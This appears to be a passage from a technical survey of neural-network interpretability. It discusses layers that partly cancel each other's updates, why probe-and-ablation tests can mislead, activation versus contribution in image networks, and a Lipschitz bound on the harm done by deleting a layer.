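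Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found partial cancellation of this sort in five of seven families of language models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. They calculated the cosine between every pair of layers' updates, rather than the accumulated states, for about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In the five families, the updates of neighbouring layers had an average cosine of about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. The updates of layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or pointed in similar directions. The cancellation was strongest in the first two-thirds of each network.

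Chance is an unlikely explanation, because two random vectors with 4,096 units rarely have a cosine more than a few hundredths from zero. The pattern also comes from training, not from the architecture. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent opposition after 5% of training, but it had appeared by 21% and strengthened after that.

One experiment tested whether a layer responds directly to the one before by scaling the earlier layer's update to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition to the update grew roughly linearly with the update's size. When the update was removed, the next layer often added something in the update's direction instead, which resembles compensation.

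They also used the Jacobian, the matrix of a layer's responses to small changes, to find which parts of an update the next layer opposes. They looked at the 50 directions that contributed most to the earlier update. In pairs of layers that opposed each other, the next layer tended either to cancel a change along such a direction almost completely or to increase it by about half. In other pairs, it mostly left changes along these directions unaltered. These directions can account for as little as 15% of an update's variance, so these results don't describe the whole update.

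On average, the cancellation is modest. If two updates have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first, and the component that does this accounts for only 4% of the second update's squared length. But the same average can result from removing some features completely and reinforcing others, as the Jacobian results suggest.

Patrawala and colleagues propose that a layer adds several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only the correct one. They don't test this directly, but it is consistent with their finding that opposition is more frequent for numbers and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, and that it increases with the length of the preceding text.

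If the idea is right, the states before and after such a pair of layers could be very similar because the second layer cancelled most of what the first added. Applying CKA to the updates wouldn't reveal this either, because an update and its exact negative arrange the inputs in the same way and so have a CKA of 1. The high CKA that Gahtan and colleagues found between neighbouring updates is therefore compatible with layers that partly cancel each other.

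### What a probe can find and what the network uses

Researchers often test what a layer represents by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property in an accessible form. It doesn't show that later layers use this information, or that this layer computed it, since the residual stream may have carried it from a much earlier layer.

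Researchers commonly test whether a network uses the information a probe finds by deleting the direction the probe relies on and checking whether the network gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this test is unreliable because a network can store the same information in several directions. Suppose two units contain the same information. Deleting the first disables a probe that relied on it, but a new probe can use the second. If later layers also use the second unit, the network's output doesn't change, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the network didn't need the information.

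Jiang trained small networks of five types on three artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a string of digits has contained an odd or even number of ones (parity). After deleting one direction from the activations, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

A stricter method repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes its direction, until no linear probe does better than chance. Deleting many directions can damage a network whatever they contain, so Jiang compared the damage with that caused by deleting the same number of random directions. The table shows the results for two pretrained models that Jiang fine-tuned on the parity task. Mamba is a type of network that updates a running state instead of using attention.

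| Model | Loss of above-chance accuracy, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 71% | 2.4% |
| Mamba-130M | 89% | 1.3% |

Deleting single directions had made the same information look almost irrelevant to these models. The exact percentages are uncertain, because results varied a lot between training runs and the procedure often reached its limit of 256 directions before the probes' accuracy fell to chance. In one run, however, a small network still solved the task after Jiang had deleted 23 directions and no linear probe could find the parity, perhaps because the network also stored the parity in a nonlinear form.

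The layer where a probe is most accurate can also differ from the layer where deleting the probe's direction does the most harm. On a task that involved counting bracket nesting depth, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but the deletion did the most harm at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. Because this test deletes only one direction, it measures how fragile each layer is, not where the model depends on the information. All of Jiang's models were small or fine-tuned for the task, so larger general-purpose models may behave differently.

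Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, distinguish a unit's activation from its contribution in image networks. Activation shows how strongly the input drives the unit, while contribution also depends on the unit's effect on the output. In the 50-layer network ResNet-50, a unit with a high activation could make the chosen class less likely. Contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels (groups of units that detect the same feature) than activations were. Two layers could therefore have almost identical activations that affect the output differently.

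### When a small change must have a small effect

A defender of the diagnostic can reply that the later layers are fixed, so they can't extract all the information that a specially trained probe or a reconstruction method could, and they may respond only weakly to small changes.

Let $g$ be everything the network does after a layer, $x$ the state that enters the layer and $f$ the layer's update. Deleting the layer changes the network's output from $g(x+f)$ to $g(x)$. If $g$ never multiplies the distance between two states by more than $K$, then

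$$\|g(x+f)-g(x)\|\le K\|f\|.$$

$K$ is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep $g$ can be. Suppose $g$ is the correct answer's score minus its closest rival's, and this lead is 3. If the update has length 0.5 and $K$ is 4, deleting the layer can reduce the lead by at most 2, so the correct answer stays ahead of that rival. If $K$ is 10, the lead could fall by as much as 5, so the bound no longer guarantees that the correct answer stays ahead.

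Cosine similarity can replace the length of the update when the next step normalises its input and so responds only to direction. If the cosine between the states before and after the layer is $r$, the distance between their directions is $\sqrt{2(1-r)}$, and the change in that step's result is at most

$$K\sqrt{2(1-r)},$$

where $K$ now applies to vectors of length 1. At a cosine of 0.99, the square root is 0.14, so the similarity has to be very high before the bound becomes tight. This version covers a single step, such as the next layer's attention. It doesn't cover the rest of a pre-norm transformer, because the residual stream also carries the state's length forward.

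The bound gives a reason to expect that deleting very similar layers will often do little harm. It also explains why a tiny update decided every answer in the earlier counterexample, since a later layer was extremely steep exactly where the update occurred.

$K$ can't be calculated from the similarity score. A researcher can find an upper bound by multiplying together the maximum steepness of each later layer, but this bound quickly becomes too large to be useful. If each of ten residual layers can at most double a change, the bound is 1,024, even though the network may never amplify a real update by nearly that much.

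A practical compromise is to multiply each coordinate of the update by the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that coordinate, and add up the results. This estimates the layer's direct effect on that output, and one backward pass provides the gradients for every layer. The estimate can be wrong if the gradient changes much between $x$ and $x+f$, but a researcher can check it by deleting the layer.
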